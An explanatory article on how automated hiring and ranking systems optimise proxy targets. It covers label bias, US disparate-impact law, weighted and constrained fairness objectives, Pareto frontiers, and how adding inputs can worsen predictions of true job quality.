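# Optimising the wrong objective: multi-attribute loss functions and proxy targets in automated hiring and ranking systems

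## How a hiring or ranking system is given a goal

Automated hiring and ranking systems give each person or item a score and sort by it. Employers use them to decide which applicants a recruiter reads first. The same method orders search results, job advertisements, social media posts and, in some health systems, patients who might need extra care. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. An engineer chooses a number to optimise, called the objective, and a training program uses past records to find the scoring rule that makes it as high as possible. If the number counts errors, engineers call it a loss, and the program makes it as low as possible. The system's owner usually wants several things at once, some of which nobody has recorded, and training does nothing to protect whatever the objective leaves out. An objective is misspecified when the scoring rule that best meets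 it is not the one the owner would choose.

As an example, a hypothetical call-centre firm wants to hire good colleagues through a process that is lawful and that applicants would accept as fair. Its only training data are ten years of application forms from people it hired and the mark from one to five that a manager gave each of them after their first year.

### From a wish to a decision

The firm's idea of a good colleague is the construct, meaning the quality it cares about but cannot measure directly. The directors decide what that idea is, if anyone does. Some of the meaning is lost even at this stage, because a team leader who values patience with angry callers and a finance director who values short calls can both say "good at the job" and believe they agree.

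Next, somebody has to choose a target variable, or label, which is the recorded quantity the system will predict. Here it is the manager's mark, which is a proxy target because it stands in for the construct. A vendor may make the choice, or someone may pick a measure because its column in the personnel file is nearly complete. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) searched the websites of 19 companies that sold algorithmic assessments to find out what each assessment predicted (it might be sales revenue, annual review scores or grit) and whose data it used. As of April 2019, eight offered to build the assessment on the client's own data, seven adapted one to the client without such data, and four did not disclose which they did.

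At this step the firm loses any information the manager missed or misjudged. If the misjudgement is larger for one group than another, the target has label bias. The firm also has marks only for people it hired, so it does not know how the people it turned away would have done.

The inputs are the only facts about an applicant that the system can use to compute a score: answers on a form, results of a game, features of a recorded interview. Engineers choose them, within what the law allows. Leaving out sex or race is a weak precaution, since other inputs can carry the same information, as happened with the résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. It can also backfire. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, consider college applicants whose teachers write weaker letters for students of one race. Only a system with race among its inputs can detect that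 these students later earn better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. That adjustment requires a later measure free of the same prejudice. Grades might be free of it, but the call-centre managers' marks might well not be, in which case including race would only help the system copy the managers more exactly.

Then comes the loss. For marks on a scale the usual choice is the mean squared error,

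L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²

where n is the number of past employees, yᵢ is the mark that employee i received, and sᵢ is the score that the rule gives to that employee's application. With unlimited data, the rule that makes L smallest gives each kind of application the average mark of past employees who sent in one like it. A perfect score would therefore be a forecast of what the firm's managers would have written down. Random slips in the marks average out as records pile up, but a consistent prejudice stays in, however many records the firm adds.

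The loss function L has no terms for fairness or lawfulness. An engineer can add them, which makes L a multi-attribute loss. The next section covers the penalty weight on each term and the choice among compromises on the Pareto frontier, where no goal can improve without making another worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that people often confuse. The trainer takes the data and the objective and produces a scoring rule. The screener is that rule, which the firm runs on applicants. Every choice described so far concerns the trainer. Kleinberg and colleagues call algorithms "exceedingly sensitive" to the choice of outcome.

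Someone has to turn the screener's scores into a ranking or a cut-off before they can be used to choose applicants. Usually a recruiter does this, based on how many people the firm has time to interview. Neither a ranking nor a cut-off preserves the size of the differences between scores, and the last applicant above the line and the first one below it may differ by less than the model's typical error. The main US guidance on selection tests, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, takes some account of this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted the guidelines jointly with three other federal bodies. Under them, evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by it, if ranking has a harsher effect on some group than the screen does.

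Finally, a recruiter makes the decision. The recruiter can overrule the ranking, but in practice only for applicants ranked high enough to be seen. The firm never hires the rest or rates their work, so it trains its next model on records that again lack ratings for them.

Kleinberg and colleagues nonetheless see an advantage in screening algorithms over unaided human judgement. An investigator can look up which outcome, inputs and sample the engineers chose, and can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the screener. Nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision in this way. These checks are possible only if the firm has kept the data and records, which Kleinberg and colleagues argue the law should require.

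A firm can now avoid building most of a hiring system by giving applications to a general-purpose language model with a written instruction. The goal then comes partly from that instruction, which is the only part the firm controls, and partly from what the model's developer trained it to do.

### Measuring what comes out

Predictive validity is the correlation between the selection score and a recorded measure of later performance. At zero the score is useless, and at one it predicts the recorded measure perfectly. If validity is 0.3 and both measures are normally distributed, a firm that hires the top fifth of applicants by score gets people whose recorded performance averages about 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of people hired at random. Under the federal guidelines, this correlation counts as criterion-related evidence. An employer may instead show that the test samples the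 work itself (content validity, as with a coding exercise for programmers) or that it measures a trait the job requires (construct validity).

The call centre's recorded measure is again the manager's mark, so a score that reproduced the managers' prejudices would have a higher predictive validity than one that left them out.

Psychologists measure differences between groups with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. Enforcement agencies instead compare outcomes, using the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply to one branch, and the firm invites 30 of the men and 12 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio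 is 15/25, or 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule in the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The gap at the branch above, for example, is not significant at the customary 5% level, because a gap at least that wide would occur about 9% of the time even if men and women had the same chance of an invitation. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A ratio of 0.8 or higher may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies look first at the selection process as a whole, and if it shows no adverse impact, they do not usually expect the employer to examine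 each part. A scoring model that favours one group can therefore be part of a process that passes.

Cohen's d and the impact ratio can diverge because the ratio depends on the recruiter's cut-off score. For example, if scores are normally distributed and d is 0.5, a cut-off that passes 90% of the higher-scoring group passes 78% of the other, for a ratio of 0.87. If the recruiter keeps the same model but raises the cut-off until only 20% of the higher-scoring group pass, 9% of the other group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

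### Treating groups differently and affecting them differently

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who marks applications down because women sent them commits disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a separate violation that can occur even when an employer applies the same rule to everyone. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. The court held that employers cannot keep practices that are neutral on their face, and even in intent, if those practices "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination.

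The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case that reaches trial. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. For a scoring system, that alternative could be the same model trained on a different target.

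An employer that tries to avoid disparate-impact liability can become liable for disparate treatment. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to change the racial balance. It would also limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest likely intent, and would require employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. If the courts agreed, adding a term to the loss function that penalises a racial gap could itself create legal risk.

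The opinion, dated 9 June 2026, declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The EEOC planned to rescind them by a final rule projected for November 2026 and effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). However, the agency cannot rescind Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, because they are part of a statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under them, and National Law Review reports that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

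### Three faults

A firm that dislikes what its system produces may be looking at any of three faults, and each needs a different repair.

The target may be a poor proxy for job performance. If managers give high marks to people who stay late, a model trained to predict those marks will favour applicants who are likely to stay late. Changing the weights in the loss does not fix this. The firm needs to predict a different record, perhaps how often a caller's problem stayed solved.

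A system may include all the goals but weight them wrongly. An engineer might add a term for the gap between men's and women's scores and give it so little weight that the gap hardly changes, or so much that the scores no longer distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. The firm can see either problem in its own figures because it measures both effects, but it cannot work out the right weight from those figures. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an elite college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades because those students had attended worse schools. An algorithm makes the size of that trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

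A loss function may omit a goal that matters to the employer. If it doesn't include staff retention, the system favours applicants who are likely to earn high ratings in their first year, even if they are likely to leave soon afterwards. The employer won't notice this until someone counts departures.

If few women reach the shortlist, any of the three may be the cause. The managers' marks may understate women's work, the term for the gap between men and women may have too little weight, or there may be no such term. Adding one supplies the missing goal but can hide the bad target. Suppose men and women do equally good work and the managers mark every woman down by the same amount. A term that equalises selection rates then undoes the harm, because the marks still rank the women correctly against each other. If the managers mark down only women who work part-time, the same term gives the firm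 the right number of women but selects some full-time women ahead of part-time women who do better work.

### Why people ask for explanations

In an influential paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people want explanations of models because a model's formal objective does not match the real consequences of using it. A hiring algorithm, Lipton writes, should serve productivity, ethics and legality at the same time, but the last two typically cannot be optimised directly. Engineers can compute the common metrics for any predictive model, however opaque, from only its predictions and the recorded outcomes. If people who have those figures still ask for an explanation, Lipton reasons, they must care about something the figures do not cover.

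Explanations do not necessarily meet the demand. Many are post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained model's output after it is produced, for example by listing how much each input contributed. Lipton grants that they can be useful without showing how the model works, but leaves open how anyone would prove one correct and "not merely appeasing". In the call centre, such an explanation would also describe only the screener, not the firm's choice of the managers' marks when it set up the trainer. A report that previous experience made up 40% of an applicant's score can be accurate without helping the firm judge whether the marks were any good.

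Lipton's remark about legality is too broad. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, and engineers can build a version of it into a loss function. But the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement. Lawyers argue case by case over whether a practice is a business necessity or an alternative is equally effective. In June 2026 the Justice Department lowered the standard it reads into "business necessity", although the statute had not changed.

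## Theory: combining performance, diversity and legal limits in one objective

An engineer who wants a system to serve several goals has to write down how they combine. Let P stand for the expected performance of the people hired and D for a measure of diversity, such as the impact ratio. In a weighted sum, the engineer picks a number w between zero and one and searches for the scoring rule that maximises

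(1 − w)·P + w·D

P is often already a weighted sum. Some police officers make a lot of arrests and others get on well with residents, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the weight a department gives to each of these strengths will affect what kind of force it ends up with.

A penalty term does the same work inside a loss. The call-centre firm could take the mean squared error and add the squared gap between men's and women's average scores:

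L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ(m − f)²

Here m and f are the average scores of men and women, and λ is the penalty weight. Psychologists use terms like this to set the weights on selection tests, a method they call multipenalty optimisation.

A weight means little unless the units are known. If P is measured in pounds of sales and the firm switches to thousands of pounds, the same w gives diversity a thousand times as much influence.

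Alternatively, the engineer can maximise P subject to a hard constraint, D ≥ r, for some floor r. Xu and Zhang formulate lawful selection this way in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. Their algorithm searches for the applicants with the highest expected quality, without exceeding the number of places or letting the impact ratio fall below a floor. It does not have access to applicants' group membership.

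In practice, the engineer can impose the floor only on the expected impact ratio, so the actual ratio in a hiring round can still fall below it. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) considers an employer who hires 30 people from 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, using a test on which both groups do equally well. The impact ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in 24% of such rounds.

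The remaining option is to solve the constrained problem for every achievable floor, plot the results as a Pareto frontier, and then choose a point on it.

### Four posts and ten applicants

Suppose the call centre has four posts and ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B, and a model predicts their performance on a scale from zero to one:

- Group A: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60
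- Group B: 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.50

The four highest scores belong to three people from A and one from B. If the firm wants more people from B, the best it can do is this:

| Hires from B | Best total score | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 60% | 20% | 0.33 (for B) |
| 2 | 3.27 | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 20% | 60% | 0.33 (for A) |

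The engineer now adds a bonus to the total for each hire from B. Hiring a second person from B lowers the total before bonuses by 0.06, because a candidate scoring 0.74 replaces one scoring 0.80. Hiring a third lowers it by a further 0.19, because a candidate scoring 0.66 replaces one scoring 0.85. With any bonus between 0.06 and 0.19, the firm hires two people from B. A bonus below 0.06 changes nothing, so an engineer who tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 might mistake the lack of change for a bug.

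Above 0.19 the system hires three people from B, and group A becomes the one with the low impact ratio. The bonus rewards every additional hire from B, although the firm wanted balance. If the bonus is replaced by a penalty on the squared gap between the two selection rates, the system hires two people from B at any penalty weight above 0.375, and never three at any weight. With a hard floor of 0.8 on the impact ratio, it also hires two.

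A bonus of 0.10 raises the score of group B's second applicant from 0.74 to 0.84, above the group A applicant who scored 0.80. If A and B are men and women, or two racial groups, a US employer cannot lawfully apply this bonus when choosing, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. To change the outcome, the employer has to change something that applies to every applicant, such as how much each test counts.

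### Exchange rates, and points that no weight can reach

Suppose the firm drops the bonus and simply requires at least two hires from B. Optimisation theory attaches a number to such a constraint, called its multiplier, which is the bonus that would have led to the same choice without the rule. It is also the rate at which the best attainable performance falls as the rule tightens. If P*(r) is the best performance possible with a floor of r, and the frontier is smooth, the multiplier is

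μ = −dP*/dr

With ten applicants, the frontier has steps instead of a slope, so a hard rule is consistent with any exchange rate between performance and diversity from 0.06 (the performance lost with the last hire from B) to 0.19 (the performance that would be lost with the next one). A firm with a hard rule has therefore accepted an exchange rate, whether or not anyone there has calculated it.

This correspondence between weights and constraints fails when the frontier is non-convex, meaning that it has a dent. Suppose a firm can buy one of three tests. People hired with the puzzle test perform 0.50 standard deviations above average, and 20% of them are women. With the questionnaire the figures are 0.42 and 30%, and with the role-play 0.40 and 40%. No test is worse than another on both counts, so all three lie on the frontier. For a weighted sum to prefer the questionnaire to the puzzle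 test, the share of women must count at least 0.8 times as much as performance. To prefer it to the role-play, the share must count at most 0.2 times as much. No weight meets both conditions. On a graph, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line inwards until it touches the frontier, so the line never reaches a point inside a dent.

A constraint avoids this problem. A firm that requires at least 30% women and otherwise wants the best performance will buy the questionnaire. Tossing a coin each year between the puzzles and the role-play would do better, averaging 0.45 on performance and 30% women, but the firm might find this hard to explain to applicants. Dents cannot occur in the ten-applicant example, because the firm gives up its weakest hire from A first and each further swap loses more performance. They tend to appear when options come as whole packages, or when one hire's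 value depends on who else is in the team.

### Drawing the frontier before choosing

Personnel psychologists knew how to find the test weights that best predict performance, but they had only trial and error for finding weights that predict almost as well with less adverse impact. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, replaced the trial and error with a computer program.

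The user enters the share of applicants to be hired, the make-up of the applicant pool and, for each test, its validity, its group difference and its correlations with the other tests. The program assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups but different averages, so it can calculate the expected performance and impact ratio for any set of weights. It first finds the weights that give the highest performance and those that give the highest impact ratio, which mark the two ends of the frontier. It then takes evenly spaced points on the straight line between those ends and moves outwards from each, at right angles to the line, until no set of weights can reach further. Each place where it stops is a point on the frontier. This technique, called normal-boundary intersection, spreads the points evenly, whereas evenly spaced values of w can leave most of them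 bunched in one part of the frontier.

In the worked example, an employer hires 15% of an applicant pool that is three-quarters White and one-quarter Black, using four measures whose properties come largely from meta-analyses. One of these, biodata, is a scored questionnaire about a person's past. Doing the job's tasks counts three times as much towards performance as contributing to the workplace in other ways.

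| Impact ratio | Average performance of hires (standard deviations) | Weight: cognitive test | Weight: structured interview | Weight: conscientiousness | Weight: biodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.87 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

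Giving up 5% of the best attainable performance raises the impact ratio from 0.30 to 0.48, and De Corte and colleagues calculate that minority hiring goes up by about half. Reaching 0.80 means giving up 40% of the performance. The program also reports the relative importance that each point implies. At 0.48, it is 0.24 for the impact ratio and 0.76 for performance, and at 0.80 it is 0.62 and 0.38. Dividing the impact ratio's importance by that of performance gives the performance lost per unit of impact ratio gained. Raising the impact ratio by 0.01 therefore lowers performance by about 0.003 standard deviations at 0.48 and about 0.016 at 0.80, five times as much.

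These figures help to explain why De Corte and colleagues want employers to see the frontier before choosing weights. An employer who has to weight diversity against performance in advance is guessing, because a weight that sounds moderate may increase diversity a great deal or hardly at all. Targets have the same problem. An employer who enters 0.80 because the four-fifths rule mentions it accepts a large loss of performance for each gain in diversity, without having seen that the first gains require a much smaller loss.

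The frontier also shows that some weights reduce performance without improving diversity. Weights that yield an impact ratio of 0.48 can give an average performance as high as 0.74 or as low as 0.52, and an employer who chooses weights by intuition may end up with the lower performance.

The curve's accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate it. De Corte and colleagues varied the validities, group differences and correlations by up to half in either direction and compared each set of optimal weights with sets it had originally beaten. The optimal weights still did better on both goals in 61 to 70% of comparisons and worse on both in at most 3%. This suggests that the weights tolerate moderate errors, but in later work De Corte, Lievens and Sackett found that fixed weights may do as well as Pareto-optimal ones even in applicant pools as large as 500. Varying the inputs also cannot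 reveal label bias. If supervisors underrate one group, the whole curve describes a trade-off between diversity and supervisors' opinions of performance.

### Is it a trade-off at all?

Many psychologists had hoped to escape the problem by adding tests with small group differences to a cognitive test. Potosky, Bobko and Roth concluded in 2005 that this often reduces adverse impact only modestly. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Sackett and colleagues give the group difference of two equally weighted tests as

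d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the separate group differences and r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests. If a test with a difference of 1.0 joins an uncorrelated test with no difference, intuition suggests 0.5 for the pair, but the formula gives 0.71.

De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2008), in *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation*, reworked the 2005 figures for an employer who hires 10% of applicants. The cognitive test alone has a validity of 0.51 and an impact ratio of 0.23. Adding a structured interview, with the weights that best predict job performance, raises the validity to 0.61 but the ratio only to 0.27, the modest gain that Potosky, Bobko and Roth had reported. With weights of 0.20 on the test and 0.80 on the interview, the validity is 0.55 and the ratio is 0.43.

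Potosky, Bobko and Roth (2008), in *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, objected that the method essentially has organisations decide whether they will "give up some validity to hopefully achieve some reduction" in adverse impact. Their subtitle, "When 'and' is optimal and 'or' is a trade-off", suggests that they would rather look for methods that improve both. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2008), in *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation*, replied that their proposal complements other remedies, since it applies once an employer has decided to combine tests. They added that trade-offs arise because validity and low adverse impact are different, though not opposite, goals.

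Both sides describe the same numbers from different starting points. The 20/80 mix is better than the cognitive test alone on both validity and diversity, but its validity is a tenth lower than that of the best-predicting mix. An employer who already uses the best-predicting mix does face the choice that Potosky and colleagues dislike, and their "hopefully" is fair, given how far luck can move the impact ratio in a single round of hiring. But keeping the best-predicting weights is also a choice about diversity, because it puts all the importance on validity.

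### Fair predictions and fair choices

An engineer might remove all information about group membership from the predictions and then rank people by the corrected scores, instead of changing the weights on tests. Zhu and Ryzhov (2022), in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, prove that this method can select worse performers than another equally fair rule. They call a rule fair if it gives every applicant the same chance of the job before anyone looks at qualifications, whatever the mix of groups in the pool.

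The most accurate prediction that meets their standard depends only on an applicant's percentile within the applicant's own group, so ranking by it means hiring the person with the highest percentile. In their counter-example, one applicant from each of two groups competes for one post. Performance is uniformly distributed between 3/8 and 5/8 in the steady group and between 0 and 1 in the variable group. Ranking by percentile gives an expected performance of 29/48, or about 0.604. If the employer instead hires the variable applicant when that person is in the top half of the variable group, and otherwise hires the steady one, expected performance rises to 5/8, or 0.625, and each applicant still has an even chance of being hired.

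Percentiles are misleading here because the same rank corresponds to different performance in the two groups. A steady applicant at the 90th percentile performs at 0.60 and a variable applicant at the 85th performs at 0.85, yet an employer using the percentile rule hires the steady one. In this small case the employer could do better still by ignoring groups and hiring whoever has the higher predicted performance. That gives an average performance of 0.628 and is also fair, since by symmetry each applicant is hired half the time.

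With many applicants the symmetry disappears, because people from the more variable group fill the top of the list even though the two groups have the same average. Zhu and Ryzhov derive the best fair rule for the general case. The employer compares the strongest applicant from each group and hires the one from the disadvantaged group if that person's predicted performance minus the other's is above a threshold, which may be negative. The threshold makes each group's chance of getting the post proportional to its number of applicants. A US employer could probably not use this rule because, like the bonus, it treats the same score differently depending on the applicant's group.

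The right score also depends on what happens after the ranking. Suppose one applicant is sure to perform at 0.6 and another is equally likely to perform at 1 or at 0. If the firm hires on the score alone, it should prefer the safe applicant. If it can interview two people before hiring one, and the interviews reveal how good they are, it should interview one of each kind. Half the time the risky applicant turns out to perform at 1, and otherwise the firm hires the safe one, for an average of 0.8. Two safe applicants would give 0.6 and two risky ones 0.75. Xu and Zhang observe that nearly all fairness methods assume the score decides who is hired, although employers mostly use scores to decide whom to interview. They argue that this mistake can lower the quality of the final hires and also produce unfair choices within the minority group.

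### Costs in training or costs afterwards

After choosing weights, an engineer has to decide where to apply them. Engineers commonly build them into the loss, on the theory that a model should learn with the right priorities. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays, giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of other cases. They trained some models on the weighted loss and others on the ordinary loss, then applied the weights to the second group's predicted probabilities.

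The models trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss than those trained with them. Their loss averaged 0.749 over five runs, against 0.805 for weighted training, and their worst run beat the best weighted one. On a standard set of small photographs, where cats were the most important class, the advantage was 27%.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training does. The model learns to tell cases apart, and it chooses what to output given what it has learned. The weights improve the choosing but can weaken the learning. If there are only two classes and the evidence puts the probability of pneumonia at q, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

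99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A probability of 5% becomes an output of 84%, 20% becomes 96%, and 50% becomes 99%. Learning to distinguish a patient at 20% from one at 50% hardly changes the output, so training rewards it little.

The weights still have to be applied at some stage, because models trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than the weighted ones. The advantage of training without weights and adjusting afterwards also shrank when the researchers scored final diagnoses instead of probabilities, and it vanished for two of the four chest conditions they tested. The experiments did not involve hiring, and weights milder than 99 to 1 should harm learning less.

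How this applies to hiring depends on the employer's goal. A firm that would rather interview a weak applicant than miss a good one can train on the ordinary loss and then lower the cut-off for everybody. A gap between groups is harder to close after training, because that generally means adjusting scores by group, which the 1991 act forbids. For that goal, US employers largely cannot use the approach that did best on X-rays.

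### When a duty becomes a price

Despite Lipton's doubts, an engineer can add a measure of the gaps between groups to the objective, but it is less clear that this has the same effect as a legal duty.

In the example with ten applicants, a bonus of 0.10 for each hire from B leads the system to hire two people from B. If B's second applicant had scored 0.68 instead of 0.74, hiring that person would have lowered the total score by 0.12, which is more than the bonus, and the system would have gone back to hiring one. Under a hard constraint, it would still have hired two. A bonus is therefore a poor way to represent a duty, because it stops having an effect once the loss in score exceeds it. Philosophers call a limit that does not give way like this a "side constraint".

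In a weighted sum of sales and fairness, a large enough gain in sales can also outweigh unlawful discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that sets an algorithm to maximise sales, and the algorithm favours white applicants because customers buy more readily from white salespeople. They regard this as unlawful disparate treatment even though the firm is acting rationally. A fairness term that counts only outcomes also leaves out the reasons for them. Two scoring rules might hire equal numbers of men and women of the same quality, but one might do so by marking down mothers and favouring other women to make up the numbers. The term would have the same value for both rules.

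Defenders of explicit weights answer that employers make these trade-offs anyway and that an algorithm makes them visible. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities when hiring budget analysts, which disadvantages African-American applicants. An algorithm can produce a series of rankings with progressively less disparate impact and show how much each would reduce predicted performance. A court could then tell a real business necessity from a pretext. A defender could add that a duty written as a hard constraint also implies a trade-off, measured by the constraint's multiplier.

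This answer works well for disparate impact, where the law requires employers to justify a harm by a need and to consider alternatives. It is much weaker for disparate treatment. The multiplier is a result of the rule, not the reason for it, so it changes with every batch of applicants while the rule stays the same. Even a firm that knows exactly how much money it loses by not favouring white salespeople has no right to pay for an exemption. A mixed approach is probably sensible, in which the engineer excludes every scoring rule that breaks a prohibition and then traces the frontier among the rest.

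Explicit weights also leave a record, which in the United States now creates legal risk whether or not the employer chooses weights that improve racial balance. If it doesn't, a rejected applicant could point to the second row of the table above as an alternative the employer refused, and argue that 5% less performance is still "equally effective". If the employer does adopt the weights in that row, its documents will show that it chose them partly for their effect on racial balance. De Corte and colleagues argued in 2007 that choosing weights this way is lawful because every applicant faces the same weights and the same cut-off, but the Office of Legal Counsel would now treat it as intentional discrimination.

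## Theory: what goes wrong when the target is a stand-in

The frontiers in the last section plotted diversity against predicted performance, which in the call centre means the marks that managers are expected to give. Suppose the model predicts those marks perfectly, but the managers mark everyone in group B 0.10 too low. The five applicants from B then deserve 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.60, and the choice among the ten applicants looks different:

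| Hires from B | Total by managers' marks | Total true quality | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.43 | 0.33 (for B) |
| 2 | 3.27 | 3.47 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 0.33 (for A) |

Hiring a second person from B gains the firm 0.04, although the marks show a loss of 0.06. Each swap brings in someone whose mark is 0.10 too low, so the marks make every swap look 0.10 worse than it is. Hiring a third person from B therefore loses the firm 0.09, rather than the 0.19 calculated from the marks.

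A frontier measured on a biased target therefore misstates how diversity affects quality, and here it even shows a loss where there is a gain. Two hires from B is the best choice for both quality and balance, so the true frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. If the managers had instead overrated group B by 0.10, the second hire from B would lower true quality by 0.16. The firm would see the same 3.33, 3.27 and 3.08 in both cases.

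The error could carry over into court. A rejected applicant who proposes the second row as an equally effective alternative has to rely on the firm's own figures, which show a loss of about 2%.

### Noise without prejudice

Imprecise measures cause problems even when they favour nobody. Suppose the call centre ranks applicants by a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with work quality, and both are normally distributed. Applicants who score x standard deviations above average will then do work that is, on average, only 0.6x standard deviations above average.

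If the firm hires the top 10%, their test scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but their work averages only 1.05. If it hires the top 1%, the figures are 2.67 and 1.60. A firm that reads the scores as quality overestimates its hires by 0.70 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. In general the disappointment is

(1 − ρ)·i

where ρ is the correlation and i is the average score of the people hired. It grows as the firm becomes more selective, because applicants reach the very top through a mixture of ability and luck. The test is still worth using, since its top 10% do much better work than people hired at random.

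Training can correct for some of this when there is plenty of data, because the model learns to predict average marks, which already allow for luck. With little data, the model overrates some kinds of application by chance, and these tend to end up at the top of the ranking.

Noise can also change who gets hired. Suppose a firm interviews local applicants in person and distant ones by phone, and the two groups do equally good work. The interviewers' errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is half that of true quality in person and equal to it by phone. If the firm sets its cut-off two standard deviations of true quality above the average, 7.9% of phone applicants pass and 3.7% of in-person applicants do, an impact ratio of 0.47. The phone applicants who pass also do worse work, averaging 1.32 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.96 for those interviewed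 in person. With a cut-off one standard deviation below average, the advantage reverses, and 76% of phone applicants pass compared with 81% of in-person applicants. A model given each interview's format could correct for this by discounting the phone ratings more heavily.

### An input that predicts the wrong thing better

Adding an input to a model can do harm when the target is a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Engineers often include every input they lawfully can, assuming that a useless one does no harm. The paper's running example is arrest records, which depend both on how people behave and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood.

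The same structure could arise in the call centre. Suppose the firm recruits permanent staff from its temps. It has a manager's mark for each temp and a floor plan showing how near each one sat to the manager. Managers give higher marks to people they can see, and temps who are hired keep their desks. The firm wants to predict how well recruits will work next year, but it can train its model only on the marks they receive that year.

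Among temps with the same mark this year, those who sat near the manager tend to get higher marks next year. But they probably did slightly worse work, because part of their mark came from where they sat. The model therefore adds points for sitting near the manager when it should subtract them.

To find when this happens in general, let Y be the construct, Y′ the proxy, X the existing inputs and Z the new one. The best predictions of the proxy without and with Z are

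s₁ = E[Y′ | X] and s₂ = E[Y′ | X, Z]

Expanding the squared errors on the construct and cancelling the Y² terms gives

E(s₂ − Y)² − E(s₁ − Y)² = (E[s₂²] − E[s₁²]) − 2(E[s₂Y] − E[s₁Y])

The two predictions have the same mean, so the first bracket is the extra variance in the scores once Z is included, which cannot be negative. Also, s₁ is the average of s₂ among people with the same X. The second bracket is therefore the average covariance between s₂ and Y among such people:

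change in error = extra variance − 2·E[Cov(s₂, Y | X)]

Adding Z always makes the scores vary more, but it improves predictions of the construct only if the new variation covaries strongly enough with the construct. If that covariance is zero or negative, adding an informative Z worsens predictions of the construct even though it improves predictions of the proxy.

When Z enters the model linearly with a coefficient c, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues get a simpler condition. Engineers should leave Z out if, among people alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy and falls with the construct, or the reverse. This is a sufficient condition, and the equation also yields an exact one. Let c* be the coefficient that Z would have in a linear model trained on the construct, and v its average variance among people with the same X. The change in error is then

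c·v·(c − 2c*)

If c is positive, adding Z makes the predictions worse whenever c* is less than half of c. An input can therefore have the correct sign and still do harm, if its weight in the marks is more than twice the weight justified by the work.

In their example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues measure all variables in standard deviations and set the links between them at 0.4. In the call-centre version, the desk and the work each raise a mark by 0.4, and one year's work has a correlation of 0.4 with the next year's. If the desk has no effect on the work, adding the desk to the model raises the correlation between the score and next year's mark from 0.22 to 0.41, but lowers the correlation between the score and next year's work from 0.16 to 0.03. Predictive validity, the only measure the firm uses, nearly doubles, but the ranking becomes almost useless for predicting who will do good work.

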